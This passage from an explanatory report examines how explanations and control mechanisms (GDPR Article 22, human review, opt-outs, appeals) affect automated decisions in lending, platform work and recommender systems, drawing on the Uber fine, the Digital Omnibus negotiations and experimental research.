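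For this applicant, though, the American notice might work better. If the bank gives its reasons straight away, she learns about the delinquent obligation without having to ask, and she finds on the same page where to dispute it. In Europe she has to know she has a right to an explanation and ask for one. The Consumer Credit Directive narrows this difference by requiring a lender to tell a refused consumer that it used automated processing and how she can contest the decision. The lender must also give her details of any credit database that led to the refusal.

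All of these letters except the one under Article 86 would alert her to the late payment. A letter that told her only to reduce her debt would not satisfy the GDPR, because it omits data the bank used, or American law, because it omits a principal reason. The bank can write the first letter without the post hoc methods that researchers have spent a decade refining. It needs only a list of the data it used, a plain description of their effects and one extra run of its formula.

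## From explanation to control over the decision

A loan applicant who receives an explanation learns about a decision the lender has already made. Control is the ability to change how a decision is made or its result. The applicant has no control over the result if the lender would refuse her whatever she did. Recourse is not control, because it leaves the decision unchanged.

| Form of control | What the applicant does | What may change |
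| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing an automated decision | Asks for a person to decide instead | Who or what decides |
| Correcting data | Shows that the late payment isn't hers | The record, and with it her score |
| Adding information | Tells the lender about savings that the formula ignores | The evidence behind the decision |
| Human review | Asks an employee to reconsider the refusal | The result, if the employee has the authority and information to change it |
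| Appeal | Takes the refusal to an ombudsman or a court | The result, and sometimes the lender's rule |
| Adjusting settings | Changes how the system treats her | Later outputs |

Correcting the data would be enough for this applicant, since it raises her score from 38 to 58. The other forms of control might not help. If she refuses an automated decision, for instance, the person who decides instead may read the same false entry. Settings are common on social media but rare in lending, because applicants who could set their own cut-off could guarantee their own approval.

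### Four steps from knowing to changing

People who expect transparency to give people control usually rely on an argument with four steps:

1. The person learns how the decision was made.
2. She can then tell whether it is wrong, or whether she objects to it for some other reason.
3. She has a channel through which to act.
4. The channel can change the result.

For a wrong decision, we can write the chance of a correction as a product:

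P(corrected) = P(learns) × P(recognises the error) × P(acts) × P(result changes),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each step works 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of wrong decisions get corrected. A better explanation mainly improves the first two steps. If reviewers reverse only 5 percent of the wrong decisions that people bring to them, no explanation can get more than 5 percent of wrong decisions corrected this way.

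Each step has failed in at least one case. In Rotterdam, few welfare recipients realised that a model had ranked them, so a person facing a home visit had no reason to ask about her score. In John-Mathews's experiment, people who got counterfactuals for a sexist refusal learned something about the model, but nothing that would reveal the sexism.

*Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) describes how, from 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People who disagreed with their profile had no formal way to appeal against it, even if they fully understood it.

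A channel can also exist without having any effect. Uber told a Dutch court that employees had reviewed the cases of several drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The most direct form of control in European law is the right to refuse an automated decision. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone, and an EU directive of 1995 turned this ban into a general right. The right is now in Article 22 of the GDPR.

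Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One of the GDPR's examples of a significant effect is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. According to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, Article 22 still applies if the human review of a decision is only a token one.

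An organisation may still make such a decision in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

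A bank that refuses the loan applicant automatically would probably rely on the contract exception. Whether automation is "necessary" for a loan contract is debatable, since banks lent money for centuries without it. Even if the exception applies, she can ask for an employee to look at her case.

Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. Its wording and placement favour a right, because it gives a person "the right not to be subject to" such a decision and appears in the chapter on individual rights. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021. The data protection authorities read it as a ban, and the CJEU agreed in its SCHUFA ruling, describing it as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke.

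The exceptions in Article 22 support reading it as a ban. If it only let people object, a bank would hardly need explicit consent, because it could automate every decision until someone objected.

Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to be invoked matters most for people who never complain. Suppose a lender with no valid exception refuses 100 people automatically, and five of them know enough to object. If Article 22 is a right, the lender has to reconsider five decisions, but if it is a ban, all 100 refusals are unlawful. A ban therefore protects people who don't know that a machine decided about them, though somebody has to enforce it, which can take years.

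### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this ban. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers gave the drivers low ratings, and permanently when the ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaints to CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

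CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the collective complaint to 2020 and attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations. The complaint had already led to smaller fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending data outside the EU.

The Dutch authority found again in 2026 that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The drivers knew they could no longer work, but they needed an explanation to find out what Uber suspected them of. Even with one, a driver who had evidence of his innocence would have needed somebody at Uber to read it.

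Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. If the fine stands, it will make automatic deactivation very expensive for other platforms. It does less for the drivers, because it does not compensate them for lost income, and a driver whom Uber locked out in 2018 had to wait eight years for the decision.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

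In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to justify. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would allow a significant decision to rest solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applied. Because this wording still rules out all other cases, Rijo may overstate the change in describing it as an attempt to move away from the ban.

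The change to the contract exception would have mattered more. Under the Commission's text, an organisation could have relied on this exception even if a human could have made the decision. Today, a small lender with ten applications a week and a loan officer with time to read them would struggle to argue that it needs automation. Under the proposal, the loan officer's availability would no longer have counted against the lender. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention, but they would have had to ask for it.

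The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first deleted the amendment in its draft of 20 February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and recommended that the Council reject any attempt to reopen the issue.

The Council reopened the question within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note dated 17 April, presents a compromise that several member states had asked for. It keeps a prohibition with limited exemptions but adds a recital under which automation can be necessary for a contract even when it isn't the only way to reach the decision. Recitals are not binding, but a bank could cite this one in court, so the compromise gives lenders part of what the Commission offered them. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May again begins with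 the person's right not to be subject to an automated decision.

The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not Article 22, so they may not have adopted the May wording. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had no position by late October and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February. Parliament and the member states must then negotiate, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

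The package could also make it harder to learn about a decision. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse, or charge for, a request for access to personal data if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. A bank might make this claim about a rejected borrower who is collecting evidence for a lawsuit. The Council's drafts require the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as trying to provoke a refusal in order to claim compensation.

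EDRi wants to add to the law that a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory. The loan applicant's request would have to be exploratory, because she does not know there is a late payment to ask about.

### Platform work, California and the United Kingdom

Three newer sets of rules differ in when a human becomes involved.

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation if it cannot. The people who oversee the platform's automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the directive protects them from dismissal for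 doing so.

The directive would have given the Uber drivers far more than Article 22 did, above all a deadline for the platform to respond. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so nobody yet knows how well it works. A platform could comply by hiring someone to approve several hundred suspensions a day, too many to review properly.

From 1 January 2027, California requires businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about employment, housing or lending, to tell people in advance and generally let them opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

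A business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Exceptions also apply to some decisions about hiring and allocating work. A refused borrower may get little from these rules, because California's privacy act largely exempts data that federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting cover.

The United Kingdom has shifted human involvement to after the decision. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles. According to Rijo, organisations may now make significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they use sensitive data. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent that permits the automation. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention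 and contest the result.

| | In force | When a human decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Before a suspension or termination |
| California's rules | From 1 January 2027 | Instead of the system if the person opts out, or on appeal |
| UK reform | Since 5 February 2026 | Afterwards, if the person asks |

The British approach is the cheapest to run, and most people who were correctly refused lose nothing by it. But it relies on affected people to start the process, so it works only as well as the explanation from which they learn that there might be something to contest.

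### Whether human review changes decisions

All these rules assume that a human reviewer will sometimes disagree with the system. Polish job centre clerks could change the profile the software proposed, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This number alone proves little because the profiles might have been right 99 percent of the time, although that seems optimistic for software that sorted people into three groups.

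It would be more informative to compare two rates:

discernment = share of wrong outputs overridden − share of correct outputs overridden.

A reviewer who never overrides the system has a discernment of zero, and so does one who overrides half of its outputs at random, even though the second looks much more independent. Researchers can measure discernment only if they know which outputs were wrong, and they rarely know this for real decisions.

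*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

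In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared 41 policies that rely on human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look safe and letting agencies blame the employees who oversee them. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

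People may not defer to algorithms more than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants, tested shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, did not show this pattern.

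The call screeners' success probably owes a lot to having the details of the phone call and access to the family's records, because a wrong score could then conflict with other evidence. An employee who reviews the loan refusal may have only the file that the formula used. When she recalculates the score, she correctly gets 38, so she may see no reason to change the decision even if she has complete authority to do so. If she calls the applicant and they go through the file together, she will hear about the late payment within minutes.

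This takes time that many reviewers don't have. An employee who handles 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Explaining the score to her may not help. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who saw explanations were less likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI was wrong.

### Adjusting the output

Other experiments let people change an algorithm's output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them more for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. They knew the model made mistakes, and many rejected it for that reason.

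In one experiment, just under half of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and the figure was almost the same when the limit was 5 points or even 2. People wanted some control but seemed to care little about how much. In a further experiment, those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

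In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) mostly confirmed that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output, though the effect was somewhat hard to reproduce. They also let some people influence how the model was built. Choosing the type of algorithm made people more willing to use it, but choosing its inputs did not. Giving people control over both the model and its output did not make them more willing to use it than either kind of control alone.

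This result is good for forecasters, because a small concession persuades them to use a model that predicts better than they do. It is more worrying for the people a decision affects. A lender could let the loan applicant move her score by up to 2 points, which would raise it from 38 to 40 and still leave her refused. If she reacted like these participants, she would feel better about the process. Nobody has shown that refused borrowers react this way, and they have more at stake than the small bonus the participants could earn. But the experiments add to the evidence that people can be satisfied with a control that does very little.

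### Testing controls from outside

One can test a control by using it and seeing what changes. Researchers have done this with the buttons that let YouTube viewers reject recommendations.

For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting YouTube videos. For some volunteers, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four types of feedback, while for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos between the groups.

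| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
| --- | --- |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, and on average removed 88 percent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44 percent did not know the button existed.

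The two studies measured different things. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly for a single topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had mixed tastes and gave feedback when they felt like it. YouTube may also have changed its system between the studies. It seems that the button can work for someone who uses it persistently but does much less for an ordinary viewer.

Mozilla's control group is the part most worth copying. A regulator could similarly test a lender's review channel by submitting applications with planted errors and requesting a review of each refusal. The share of refusals that the lender corrected would show how effective the channel is, which customer surveys would not.

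### Control without explanation

Some forms of control do not depend on explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling. A user can switch to it without knowing what the profile contained or how it affected her feed. A plain right to a human decision would not require an explanation either, nor would a rule that lenders must ask applicants to confirm their data before deciding.

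This kind of control has the advantage of not depending on how well people understand statistics. In John-Mathews's experiment, the more revealing explanations mainly helped people with higher education. Asking applicants to confirm an entry about a late payment would help almost everyone who can read.

A right to a human decision is harder to use well without an explanation of the automated one. If a formula approves everyone who scores 50 or more, an applicant with a score of 60 would be foolish to opt out, since a loan officer might refuse her. An applicant with a score of 38 has little to lose. Without an explanation, neither knows whether the formula would approve her. Opting out makes most sense after a refusal, but a person who may only opt out in advance has to guess what the formula would decide.

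A human decision may also be worse, because loan officers make mistakes and have prejudices. If the loan applicant demands a human decision and the officer refuses her because of the same late payment, she has used her control over the decision but is no closer to finding the error. A one-line answer to a what-if query, and someone to send it to, would have helped her more.

### Explanation without control

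Lenders and public authorities can also explain a decision accurately but give people no way to change it. The explanation can still help people plan. A refused borrower who knows the rule can try a lender with a different one, and a driver who knows that low ratings will get his account closed can look for other work before it happens.

Such an explanation becomes more powerful when people pool what they know. A driver who learns that software closed his account can do very little if Uber does not answer him. The 171 French drivers had no more control individually, but together they gave a human rights organisation enough material for a complaint, and two regulators then spent years on it. Uber no longer makes these decisions without human involvement.
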